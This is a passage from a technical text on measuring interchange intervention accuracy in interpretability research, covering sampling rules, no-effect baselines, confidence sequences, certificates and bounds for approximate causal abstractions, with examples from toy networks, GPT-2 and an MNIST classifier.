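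How sources and bases are paired may matter less when searching for a site than when testing it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* kept the same training inputs but shuffled which source went with which base. The score fell from 91.40 to 90.06 when the search aimed at the algorithm's answers, and from 89.94 to 89.87 when it aimed at the model's own. These small drops came from shuffling the pairs used to find the site, so they don't show that shuffling the test pairs would leave a score unchanged.

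### The direction of the swap and the choice of variables

Populations with the same q and baseline can still give different accuracies. Neuron E fails only when the base has an equal first pair and the source has an unequal one. It therefore scores 100% if a researcher tests only swaps from unequal to equal, but 66.7% (972 of 1,458 tests) if she tests only swaps from equal to unequal. In both cases q is 1 and the baseline is zero.

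Many experiments copy activations in only one direction, for example always from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. To guard against this, Li and colleagues require both agreement for every variable and swaps that succeed in both directions. In the AND network, only three of the six pairs of different inputs (50%) pass this test.

The choice of variables has a similar effect. Suppose the shortcut network has a neuron that records Y2 correctly, and the later layers get information about the second pair only from that neuron. Swaps of Y2 then never fail, so the average score for the two variables is 96.3%, although the score for Y1 is still 92.6%. Swapping both variables at once, each from its own source input, also gives 92.6%, because the fault in the first pair occurs just as often. The baseline for these double swaps is 41/81 (50.6%), which is lower than the 55.6% baseline for Y1 alone.

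If every allowed intervention were equally likely, double swaps would make up 97.6% of the tests, because there are 81 times as many of them as swaps of Y1 alone. In their experiments with DAS, Geiger and colleagues instead chose at random between single and double swaps. Scoring each kind of swap separately avoids the problem.

### Dropping inputs that the network gets wrong

A correct algorithm cannot explain a wrong answer, so researchers often test only inputs that the network gets right. This can be reasonable, but it limits the claim to those inputs and sometimes excludes the ones that would expose a fault in the explanation.

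The two-squares network gives the wrong answer on the 9 inputs that begin with two squares, and all its failed swaps have one of these inputs as the source. If the researcher drops them, the remaining 72 inputs give 5,184 pairs and the IIA rises from 88.9% to 100%. The shortcut network answers every input correctly, so dropping the inputs a network gets wrong leaves its IIA at 92.6%. The two-squares network now scores higher than the shortcut network instead of lower. If she drops the 9 inputs only as bases and keeps them as sources, the two-squares network still scores 88.9%.

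Wu and colleagues filtered their inputs before they began. Alpaca made too many errors when the two price limits were very close together or very far apart, so they kept the difference between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars. The model still got only 85% of the remaining questions right. They then compared the highest IIA for the algorithm with two yes-or-no variables on different sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Task accuracy | Highest IIA |
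|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 0.86 |
| Only those the model gets right | 100% | 0.88 |
| Only those the model gets wrong | 0% | 0.71 |

They find it notable that the last IIA is far above the task accuracy of zero, and suggest that the model uses the same mechanism when it gets the answer wrong. But zero is the wrong baseline. If there are two possible answers and the network is wrong on the base, a swap that has no effect still counts as a match whenever it should change the correct answer. The no-effect baseline on such bases is therefore q instead of 1 − q. In the two-squares network, a site with no effect would score 66.7% on the nine bases that the network gets wrong.

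For Alpaca, the baseline on wrong answers would be about 0.5 if the swaps changed the correct answer about half the time. A score of 0.71 would still be above that baseline, but by much less than it is above zero. The scores also varied across layers and positions in much the same way as on the full set of inputs, with a correlation of 0.84, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism.

### How much of the network's state to replace

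When the high-level model has hundreds of variables, the number replaced at once can matter more than anything else. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. He then made smaller versions that kept only some of the 512 neurons in the second hidden layer, and treated each as a high-level model of the original. He tested whether the two networks gave the same answer after matching swaps.

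In each test, every neuron kept in the smaller network takes its value from a second image with probability p. If the network keeps 256 neurons, an average of about 26 values are replaced at p = 0.1 and 128 at p = 0.5. The table shows the estimated IIA for three ways of shrinking the network. The first merges the removed neurons into the others using learned linear formulas, the second keeps the neurons whose activations vary most, and the third keeps neurons at random.

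| Method | Neurons kept | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Most variable | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Random | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Merging | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| Most variable | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |

With 256 neurons, the merged network falls from near-perfect agreement to agreement in little more than half of the tests, even though both networks and the alignment are unchanged. The comparison between methods also changes. Merging is almost tied with keeping the most variable neurons at p = 0.1, but the two methods are 13 points apart at p = 0.5. With 128 neurons, merging is ahead by 3.9 points at p = 0.1 and behind by 1.0 point at p = 0.5. That last difference is well within the 4.6-point margin of error, so the data do not establish that merging is worse at p = 0.5.

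The choice of measure also begins to matter when the swaps are larger. Asiaee compared the share of matching answers with scores based on the KL divergence and on the distance between the outputs. For p up to 0.2, he could not distinguish the three statistically. At p = 0.5, the network he tested had a share of matching answers of 0.674 but a KL-based score of 0.578, a gap too large to attribute to sampling error.

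At p = 0.5, half of the kept neurons take their values from one image and half from another, a random mixture that an ordinary image is unlikely to produce. The two networks can score low there and still agree well under small changes, so Asiaee treats the two values of p as separate claims, one about mild swaps and one about severe swaps. The high scores at p = 0.1 also need a baseline. If replacing a tenth of the neurons rarely changes the smaller network's output digit, most of the tests only check that both networks keep giving the same answer as before.

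### What to report

Asiaee's checklist asks researchers to state the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and the score they are averaging, and he recommends repeating the evaluation with both weak and strong interventions. For an IIA, this means reporting

- the sampling rule, including how sources depend on bases, which variables are replaced together and which inputs were dropped;
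- q, with separate scores for tests in which the output should and should not change;
- the no-effect baseline, measured on the network itself if it makes errors;
- the IIA under several test populations, each with its margin of error.

The results for neuron E in the shortcut network could look like this. The scores here are exact, so they need no margin of error.

| Test population | q | No-effect baseline | IIA where output should change | IIA |
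|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordered pairs | 44.4% | 55.6% | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| Base and source identical | 0% | 100% | No such tests | 100% |
| Equal and unequal first pairs equally common | 50% | 50% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Source differs from base in one object | 33.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| Only tests in which the output should change | 100% | 0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Only swaps from unequal to equal | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
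| Only swaps from equal to unequal | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The score on tests in which the output should change varies less across populations than the overall IIA. It is 83.3% in all four populations that contain swaps in both directions, and the last two rows show that all the failures occur in one direction. The researcher should choose her main population before she sees any results, based on the inputs and interventions her claim is about. Otherwise she could pick the row that best supports her claim.

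## Estimating the score from a finite number of runs

The shortcut network's score of 92.6% is exact, because we can run all 6,561 tests. With a language model, a researcher runs perhaps a few thousand tests and reports the share that match. This share estimates the population score, which is the probability-weighted average over every intervention in the test population. Li and colleagues define IIA as a proportion over a finite set of input pairs, and for that set the score is certain. It becomes uncertain when applied to other pairs, as it is in almost every claim about a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable estimates can give people unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

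### A fixed number of independent tests

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 tests of the shortcut network at random and 926 of them match. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of the population score, where n is the number of tests and log is the natural logarithm. For δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000 the margin is 4.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.3% to 96.9%. If she repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the population score.

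To get a margin of ε, she needs

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the score to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 tests. Estimating it to within half a point takes four times as many. Asiaee recommends the formula for planning because it doesn't require guessing the score in advance.

Hoeffding's interval is wider than necessary when most tests succeed. Each IIA test either matches or doesn't, so the number of matches has a binomial distribution, and the researcher can use the exact binomial interval instead. This interval excludes any population score under which the observed number of matches, or a more extreme one, would have a probability below 2.5%. For 926 matches out of 1,000, it runs from 90.8% to 94.1%. Near this score, a margin of one percentage point takes about 2,700 tests, compared with 18,400 using Hoeffding's interval.

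### What zero failures in n tests shows

If the population failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when f is larger than about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. (The one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound gives only 7.1%.)

A researcher whose random tests all pass cannot conclude that the network never fails. Suppose a network for hierarchical equality fails exactly one of the 6,561 tests. Its worst-case error is 1, but 300 random tests have only a 4.5% chance of including the failure. For a 95% chance of finding it, she would need about 19,700 random tests, three times as many as it takes to run every test once. With a language model she can't run every test, and however many random tests it passes, it could still have a failure too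 rare for them to have found.

A worst-case guarantee therefore needs an assumption as well as data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) assumes that the right high-level model belongs to a known class of candidates. The method repeatedly runs the least demanding intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, then keeps the candidates that predicted the network's output. Where the assumption held, all 53,496 runs produced a certificate that was correct for every intervention within a stated radius. But in one group of networks, the assumption failed on 8% of the images.

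### Pairs built from a small pool of inputs

The intervals above require independent tests. A pool of 32 inputs gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 ordered pairs, but each input appears in 63 of them, so one unusual input can affect many results.

*Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (2017) explains Hoeffding's solution. We can divide the 32 inputs into 16 pairs that share no inputs, so their results are independent. For IIA, each pair's result is the average of the two directions of the swap. The average over all pairs of different inputs equals the mean of the 16-pair averages over all such divisions, so it satisfies the same bound as 16 independent tests. The bound in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* has this form and gives a margin of 34 points for 32 inputs. Treating the pairs as 1,024 independent tests would give 4.2 points.

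The guarantee holds even for the worst kind of dependence, so the real error is often smaller. For the shortcut network, the scores from random pools of 32 inputs have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, about the same as for 64 independent tests. Still, 2.3% of such pools contain no input that begins with two pentagons. With one of those pools, the network passes all 1,024 tests, and a researcher who applied the 3/n rule to them would conclude that the failure rate was below 0.3%, when it is actually 7.4%.

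*Removing the floor from Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for finite-population U-statistics* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) slightly improves the bound for pools drawn without repetition from a finite population. If each test uses k inputs, a pool of n inputs counts as n/k independent tests, rather than n/k rounded down. Replacing Y1 and Y2 from two different sources uses three inputs (a base and two sources), so 32 inputs count as 10.7 tests instead of 10. It is usually better to draw a new base and a new source for every test than to reuse inputs from a pool.

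### Stopping when the number looks good

Suppose a researcher plans 100 tests of the shortcut network but will stop early if the first 20 all match. This happens 21% of the time, and she then reports an IIA of 100%. Reporting an ordinary 95% interval doesn't solve the problem, because each time she checks the results, there is another chance that the interval misses the true score, and if she keeps testing and checking, it eventually will.

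A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, that all contain the population score with probability at least 1 − δ. The researcher can therefore stop whenever she likes. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* includes a simple version based on Hoeffding's inequality. It divides the permitted error probability among the sample sizes:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These amounts add up to δ, and the margin after n tests is Hoeffding's margin with δₙ in place of δ. At 95% confidence, the margin after 5,000 tests is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 points if the researcher had fixed the sample size in advance.

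Betting intervals are usually much narrower. To test whether the failure rate could be some value m, the researcher starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each result before seeing it. Write B = 1 for a failure and B = 0 for a match. A bet of λ multiplies her capital by

1 + λ(B − m)

If m is the true failure rate, the game is fair, and her capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. She can therefore rule out any m for which her capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

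For example, to certify an IIA of at least 90%, she has to rule out a failure rate of 10%. With λ = −½, each match multiplies her capital by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If there are no failures, her capital passes 20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's procedure starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it automatically, so it takes 64 tests. With the largest bet the rules allow, she would need only 29 matches, but a single failure would reduce her capital to zero.

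Asiaee applied both methods to smaller versions of his digit-recognition network, replacing each kept neuron's value with probability 0.1. The table shows how many tests he needed at 95% confidence, with a limit of 10,000.

| Smaller network | Estimated IIA | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.90, betting | 0.95, Hoeffding | 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 neurons kept | 1.000 | 889 | 64 | 4,172 | 125 |
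| 256 most variable neurons | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 | 6,888 | 252 |
| Merged to 256 neurons | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 | 9,849 | 342 |
| 128 most variable neurons | 0.917 | Over 10,000 | 4,725 | Not certified | Not certified |

The first row compares the network with itself, so no test can fail. The Hoeffding sequence still needs 889 tests, because its margin doesn't fall below ten points until then. Most of the difference between 93 and 1,219 tests for the merged network therefore comes from the statistical method. In the last row, the score is so close to 0.90 that even the betting method takes thousands of tests.

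Asiaee also tested the sequences in simulations with 500 runs per setting. In one version, the experimenter checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The Hoeffding sequences contained the true score in every run. The betting sequences contained it in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting, and he reports that this rate was never below the guaranteed level.

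### Looking for failures without changing the score

A researcher who has seen some failures may want to run more tests like them, but this changes the test population. In the two-squares network, for example, every failure has a source among the nine inputs that begin with two squares. Suppose she draws the source from these nine in 30% of tests and from all 81 inputs in the other 70%. The nine inputs are then the source in 37.8% of tests instead of 11.1%, and the share of matches falls from 88.9% to 62.2%.

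Importance weighting corrects for this. She multiplies each result by

weight = (probability in the original population) ÷ (probability under the new sampling rule)

Each failure then has a weight of 0.294, so the estimated failure rate returns to 0.378 × 0.294 = 11.1%. Because 70% of the draws are ordinary, no weight can exceed 1/0.7 = 1.43, so one rare result can't dominate the estimate. Asiaee proves that the weighted estimate remains correct on average even if the sampling rule changes after every result, provided that each new rule is chosen before the next result is seen.

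This made certification slower in his experiments. For the version with the 256 most variable neurons, ordinary sampling took 64 tests to certify 0.90 and weighted sampling took 131. He concludes that adaptive sampling is more useful for finding failures, but the evidence is weak. In a comparison of how many tests it took to show that a score was below 0.70, the median was 88 for ordinary sampling and 118 for a rule that learned from past failures. Failures were common in that comparison, since the IIA was only about 0.55. Concentrating the tests should help more when failures are rare and the researcher has some idea where to look.

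A researcher comparing two explanations can use the same inputs and interventions for both and estimate the difference in their scores directly. Asiaee did this for the merged network and one with randomly chosen neurons. The estimated difference was 3.3 points, with a margin of error of 6.7 points using Hoeffding's inequality and 1.6 points using the betting method, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

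### Reporting the best of many sites

Suppose 100 sites all have a population score of 90%, and a researcher runs 100 independent tests on each. There is a 91% chance that at least one site scores 96% or more. If she reports only the highest-scoring site, with an ordinary confidence interval, she will overstate its score.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of sites. All the intervals are then correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so she can pick any site she likes. With 100 sites, Hoeffding's formula requires about 41,500 tests per site for a margin of one point, instead of 18,400. The correction slightly more than doubles the tests per site, but most of the increase in the total comes from testing 100 sites. She can save tests by dropping clearly worse sites as she goes, or by retesting only the winner on new pairs, which needs no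 correction.

The correction has to include every layer, site size and random start she tried. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists methods for testing many hypotheses at once among the contributions statisticians could still make to interpretability, where researchers may screen thousands of neurons.

### What finite experiments can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's inner workings. They call a rule a certificate if it asserts a false claim with probability at most α, however long the experiment runs. They prove that any certificate that is sure to establish a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

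log(1/α) / D\*

tests. D\* is the information that each test provides, under the best choice of tests, to distinguish the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim is false.

For the claim that a site's IIA is above a threshold t, when its true IIA is s, this is the KL divergence between the two scores:

D\* = s log(s/t) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − t))

To certify that the shortcut network scores above 90%, a researcher therefore needs at least 737 tests on average at α = 0.05. If the true IIA of the merged network in Asiaee's experiment is 0.984, the minimum for certifying a score above 90% is about 51 tests, so his 93 tests with betting were not far above the minimum.

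The theorem also covers the worst case, where D\* is zero. A certificate then asserts the claim with probability at most α, even if the claim is true. This applies to the claim that a network never fails when tests are drawn at random from an unlimited population, because there are always networks that fail so rarely that each test provides almost no information to rule them out.

To find out how often researchers would draw false conclusions, He and colleagues needed models for which they knew the right answer. They used the task with sentences like "Kristi gave it to" and tested GPT-2 Small and five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random seed. In each model they selected 14 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. They then ran interchange interventions on all 16,384 subsets of these heads for 2,048 prompt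 pairs, which gave them the exact IIA of every subset for that population of pairs.

He and colleagues tested the claim that some set of at most two heads (three in GPT-2 Small) had an IIA above a threshold. They set the threshold half a point above the best set's true score, so the claim was false. They then imitated common practice by estimating the IIA of all 106 candidate sets (470 in GPT-2 Small) on the same prompts and accepting the claim if any estimate was above the threshold. Averaged over the six models, this procedure accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Using their own certificates, they accepted no false claims in 3,600 trials on such claims.

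Choosing the best of many candidates contributed little to these errors. A binomial calculation for only the best set in each model gives almost the same rates, 38% and 17%. The main cause is that half a point is only about one standard error for a score of 95% on 2,000 prompts.

Selection mattered more in an experiment that tested 42 candidate sets in small recurrent networks. The best set scored 89.5%, just below the 90% threshold. With 32 tests per candidate, the researchers would have accepted the false claim 93% of the time, compared with 56% if they had tested only the best set.

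The number of runs needed for a certificate rises steeply as the score approaches the threshold. The next table covers true claims about sets of three heads in GPT-2 Small, where the best set has an IIA of 0.905.

| Best set's margin over the threshold | Lower bound on tests | Median tests used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 397 | 4,458 |
| 2 points | 1,441 | 11,080 |
| 1 point | 5,456 | 31,983 |
| 0.5 points | 21,194 | 98,648 |
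| 0.25 points | 83,496 | 399,209 |

For small margins, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of tests needed. The certificates also require finding the best of 470 sets, which the lower bound doesn't account for. He et al. do this by averaging the evidence for the candidates. Multiplying the evidence is also valid, but it took 5 to 143 times as many tests in the language models because every weak candidate reduced the product. A Bonferroni correction with confidence sequences designed for match-or-mismatch results did about as well as averaging.

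They then tried the method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before running the first test for each claim, they recorded the candidate sets and a predicted number of tests. They drew a new prompt pair for every test. They certified 220 of 223 claims with between 32 and about 45,000 tests each, and 89% of the test counts were within the predicted 80% range. Each certificate had its own 5% error level, so the guarantee would have allowed about 11 false certificates on average if every claim had been false. Every certified set also scored above its threshold on a separate sample.

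The three claims that could not be certified all concerned the smallest model, with a threshold of 98%. After 200,000 tests for each claim, the most-tested sets scored between 98.04% and 98.10%.

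## Inferring from the average score to particular cases and to combined errors

Suppose a researcher has established that a site's IIA is 95% over her test population. Someone using this result often wants to know the success rate for one kind of input, or for replacing two variables at once. In the bounds below, ε is the failure rate in the whole test population. If the researcher has only an estimate of ε, she can use the upper end of its confidence interval.

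### Groups of tests

Let m be the share of the tests that belong to some group. The failures in the group cannot outnumber all the failures, so m times the group's failure rate is at most ε. Therefore

failure rate in the group ≤ ε/m

At an IIA of 95%, this allows the following.

| Group's share of the tests | Highest possible failure rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
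| 5% or less | 100% |

In hierarchical equality, each pair of base and source inputs is one of 6,561 tests, or about 0.015%, so an accuracy below 100% cannot rule out a failure on any particular pair.

The bound cannot be tighter without further information, because all the failures may lie in one group. This happens in both of our faulty networks. The two-squares network, whose later layers misread the activation for two squares, has a failure rate of 1/9. Tests whose sources begin with two squares also make up 1/9 of the total, so the bound on their failure rate is 100%, and all of them fail. In the shortcut network, the bound for bases that begin with two pentagons is (2/27)/(1/9), or 66.7%, which is their actual failure rate.

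| Group of tests | Share | Failures, two-squares network | Failures, shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source begins with two squares | 11.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Source begins with another equal pair | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Source begins with an unequal pair | 66.7% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Base begins with two pentagons | 11.1% | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Any other base | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% |

One activation causes all of the two-squares network's failures, as sorting the results by source shows. Sorting them by base gives an IIA of 88.9% for every base, so a researcher who sorted only that way might take the failures for random noise.

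*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) reverses the calculation for ordinary model performance. It starts with an acceptable level of performance and finds the smallest share such that every larger group reaches that level. If we accept a failure rate of up to 25%, an IIA of 95% guarantees that no group with at least 20% of the tests exceeds it. The method considers only groups defined by chosen features, which makes the guarantee less demanding but easier to misread. If those features describe only the base, the worst group in the two-squares network fails 11.1% of the time.

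An experiment by Li and colleagues shows the same unevenness in a language model. They trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each condition is true half the time, and found a site with an IIA of about 0.78 for the final answer. The IIA was high when "o1 and o2" had the same value in the base and source inputs, and low when the values differed. If the conditions are independent, the values differ in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 37.5% of the tests. Those tests could fail up to 59% of the time (0.22/0.375) if all the others succeeded.

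### Moving to a different test population

A new population may contain the same tests with different probabilities. If it draws no test more than r times as often as the old population did, each failure counts at most r times as much, and so

new failure rate ≤ rε

The bound for groups is the special case r = 1/m, because restricting the tests to a group with share m makes each test in that group 1/m times as likely.

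Another bound uses the total-variation distance δ, the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any set of tests. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of the individual tests. The IIA is the probability of the set of tests that match, so it can differ between the populations by at most δ.

The table applies both bounds to neuron E in the shortcut network, starting from the 7.4% failure rate over all ordered pairs.

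| New population | r | Limit from r | δ | Limit from δ | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and unequal first pairs equally common | 2.25 | 16.7% | 19.4% | 26.9% | 8.3% |
| Only tests in which the output should change | 2.25 | 16.7% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 16.7% |
| Only swaps from equal to unequal | 4.5 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 85.2% | 33.3% |
| Source differs from base in one object | 10.1 | 75.0% | 90.1% | 97.5% | 5.6% |

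The limit from r is lower in every row, but it is useless if the new population contains a test that was absent from the old one, because r is then infinite. The limit from δ still applies. If a researcher replaces 2% of her tests with a new kind, δ is 2%, and an IIA of 95% cannot fall below 93%.

Small changes in a sampling rule can make r enormous. In Asiaee's digit-recognition experiment, the score of the merged network with 256 neurons fell from 0.984 to 0.559 when he raised the probability of replacing each neuron's value from 0.1 to 0.5. A test that replaces all 256 values is 5²⁵⁶ (roughly 10¹⁷⁹) times as likely under the second rule. The two populations also barely overlap, so δ is almost 1. Neither bound therefore usefully limits how far the score can fall.

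Inferring from hard tests to ordinary ones is easier. For the earlier mixture of 70% ordinary tests and 30% tests aimed at suspected failures, r is at most 1.43, so a 2% failure rate in the mixture means a failure rate of at most 2.9% in ordinary use.

One can also choose in advance the conditions under which a claim should hold. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines the abstraction error over a chosen set of environments and interventions, with one rule for aggregating over environments and another for interventions. If both rules take the maximum, the result is an upper bound on the error for every case in the chosen set, but not for cases outside it.

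### Replacing one variable or several

Tests that replace Y1 or Y2 alone never produce most of the states that result from replacing both. So even if every single-variable test succeeds, the results don't limit how often joint replacements can fail.

A small network for hierarchical equality shows how far apart the two scores can be. Its hidden layer stores which objects make up each pair, using the site for Y1 for the first pair and the site for Y2 for the second. It also has a spare copy of each site, which the alignment leaves unmapped. The later layers compare the sites with their copies and follow two rules:

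- If at most one site differs from its copy, they give the correct answer for the pairs stored in the sites.
- If both sites differ from their copies, they give the wrong answer for those pairs.

The sites agree with their copies on all 81 ordinary inputs, so the network's output is correct for each one. Replacing only Y1 or only Y2 can make just one site differ from its copy, so the IIA is 100% for each variable.

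For a joint test, we draw a separate source for each variable. Each source has a 1/9 chance of containing the same pair as the base, so both sites differ from their copies in 8/9 × 8/9 = 64/81 of the tests. The network fails all of these, so its IIA for joint replacements is 17/81, or 21.0%, below the no-effect baseline of 50.6%.

The rule that produces wrong answers is artificial, but a network with redundant storage could plausibly use the copies when both sites look corrupted. It would ignore the joint replacement and repeat its answer to the base input, which is correct only when the replacement should leave the answer unchanged. The single-variable scores would still be 100%, and the joint score would be 60.5%.

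In Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network, it happens to be safe to infer from single replacements to joint ones, because every swap leaves the hidden layer in a state that some ordinary input produces. We know this from the network's wiring, since the single-variable scores don't show it.

The exact claim covers joint replacements, both in Sutter and colleagues' definition and in the version that Lorenz and Tull base on interchange interventions. The number of sets of variables to test grows from three for an algorithm with two intermediate variables to 1,023 for one with ten.

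Studies of circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, face the same difficulty when they measure each component's effect on behaviour. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), the joint effect of several components can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and scores for individual components cannot isolate these interactions. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that backup paths for the same function typically behave like an OR gate, so disabling one path changes little while another still works. Searching for such gates by intervening on every combination quickly becomes impractical.

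### Combining an exact abstraction with an approximation

An IIA of 95% might suggest that the network is a slightly flawed version of an ideal network that follows the algorithm exactly. Beckers and colleagues examine when an approximate abstraction can be split this way, into an approximation by an ideal system and an exact abstraction of that system. In their example, the ideal gas law, we first assume that gas particles collide without friction, which is approximately true, and then replace their kinetic energies with a temperature.

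Two models count as similar if they differ only in their equations. One is an α-approximation of the other if their states are at most α apart in every context and under every allowed intervention. Such an approximation can be combined with an exact abstraction in two ways.

Proposition 5.1 covers an exact abstraction followed by an approximation. Suppose an algorithm H is an exact abstraction of the network, and a simpler algorithm H′ is within α of H. Then H′ is also within α of the network. The network's translated state is always identical to the state of H, so H′ is equally far from both.

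In Proposition 5.2, the approximation comes first. The real network L′ is within α of an ideal network L, and H is an exact abstraction of L. Here the error can grow, because we measure α between network states but want to know the distance between high-level states. The proposition therefore guarantees only an error of at most kα, where

k = max over u and i of d_H(τ(L′(u, i)), τ(L(u, i))) / d_L(L′(u, i), L(u, i))

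The numerator is the distance after translation, and the denominator is the distance before it. If τ averages the temperatures on a grid, and we measure the distance between two grids by their largest difference at any point, k is at most 1. But suppose τ translates a neuron's value into True if it is above 0.5 and False otherwise. If the value is 0.49 in the real network and 0.51 in the ideal one, τ turns a difference of 0.02 into a difference between False and True. If we count that as a distance of 1, k is at least 50.

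The formula for k is also of limited practical use, because calculating k requires comparing the translated states of L and L′ in every case, and the largest difference between them already bounds the error. A property of τ that bounds k for any pair of models, such as never increasing distances, is more useful.

For classifiers, the margin between the top answer and the runner-up can do a similar job. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) compares a network with a reduced version of it under matching interchange interventions. If none of the output scores differs by more than c, the top answer's lead can shrink by at most 2c, so the answer can change only if the lead was 2c or less. This gives

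failure rate ≤ Pr(lead ≤ 2c) + Pr(largest score difference > c)

For example, if 3% of the tests have a lead of 2c or less and the scores differ by more than c in another 1%, the two networks disagree in at most 4% of tests.

### Approximate abstractions with no exact model behind them

The two propositions start from an exact abstraction. Starting from an approximate abstraction is harder, because some approximate abstractions do not break down into an exact abstraction and an approximation. Beckers and colleagues give two examples where such a breakdown would require a causal loop.

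In Example 5.3, the low-level model has three variables, A, B and C, which are all 0 unless someone intervenes. The high-level model records only whether A and B differ and whether B and C differ. It always predicts that neither pair differs. The allowed interventions set A or B to 0 or 1. None of them fixes either high-level variable, so each translates into no intervention on the high-level model. Setting B to 1 makes B differ from both A and C, so the high-level model is wrong about both pairs.

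To repair the low-level model, we would have to change its equations so that the three variables always agree. Whenever someone set A or B, the other would have to copy it. A and B would then depend on each other, which the theory does not allow.

Example 5.4 is about repairing the high-level model while leaving the low-level model unchanged. The low-level variables form a chain in which X1 determines X2 and X2 determines X3. The high-level variable Y1 is the pair (X1, X3), and Y2 is X2. Setting X1 changes X2, so Y2 must depend on Y1. Setting X2 changes X3, so Y1 must also depend on Y2. No model without feedback can satisfy both requirements.

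The alignment in this example is constructive, since each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. But one group contains both a cause and an effect of the other. This could also happen in a neural network if the site for one variable included neurons from the first and third layers while the site for another was in the second. Sites in a single layer, as in hierarchical equality, avoid this problem.

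### An exact model that may be nothing like the network

Theorem 5.6 seems somewhat reassuring. If an algorithm is an approximate abstraction of a network under a constructive alignment, then it is an exact abstraction of another low-level model with the same variables as the network. Beckers and colleagues also show that we can find this model in polynomial time.

The theorem is slightly too general as printed. If we remove C from Example 5.3, A and B form a single group and the alignment is constructive, but the repair still needs a loop. The proof chooses a low-level state for each intervention without ensuring that the state keeps the values set by the intervention. The construction works if we preserve those values and every intervention sets a whole site, as interchange interventions do.

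With that correction, the exact model works as follows:

1. Translate the input and the intervention into the algorithm's terms.
2. Run the algorithm.
3. Give each site an activation that translates into the algorithm's value, keeping any activation that the intervention has set.
4. Hold every unmapped neuron at a constant value, unless someone intervenes on it.

The exact counterpart has the same variables and possible values as the real network, but need not share any of its equations. It exists however large the approximation error is, so even a network that gave the opposite of the algorithm's answer on every test, with an IIA of 0%, would have one. The counterpart need not have an architecture that anyone could train, since its output may depend directly on the sites without passing through the later layers.

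The theorem therefore does not support the claim that a network with an IIA of 95% "almost runs" the algorithm, if this means that its mechanism is close to one that runs it exactly. Chang and colleagues similarly treat a high IIA as evidence that a match holds for the pairs tested, not as proof that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

The IIA can correctly be read in a weaker way, as the share of tested interventions on which the real network gives the same answer as any exact counterpart that translates the inputs in the same way. Such a counterpart gives the algorithm's answer on every test, so its answers agree with the two-squares network's on exactly 88.9% of tests. The IIA doesn't measure how much of the network one would have to change to obtain the counterpart.

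In our small networks, we can see that the necessary change is modest. Disconnecting neuron P from the later layers repairs the shortcut network without altering any of its 81 ordinary answers. The two-squares network needs later layers that treat the activation for two squares as equal, which also corrects its nine wrong answers. I would accept "almost runs the algorithm" as a description of either network because its repair is small, not because of its score. For a language model, someone would have to produce the repaired network and measure its distance from the original. If that distance were α, Proposition 5.2 would limit the algorithm's error to kα.

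### Errors over several steps

Researchers sometimes simplify a model in stages, for example by reducing a language model to a circuit and then describing the circuit with an algorithm. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that the errors of the steps should limit the error of the whole. They show that this fails when error is measured by the KL divergence, even in a model of a room with two air conditioners.

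Each air conditioner has 100 settings, and the temperature also runs from 1 to 100. In the full model, temperatures above 1 are fairly common when both machines are at 100, less common when only the first is at 100, and rare otherwise. The first simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and the next removes the influence of the first air conditioner. The table compares the predicted temperatures when someone sets both machines to 100.

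| Models compared | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full model and first simplification | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| First and second simplifications | 0.39 | 0.22 |
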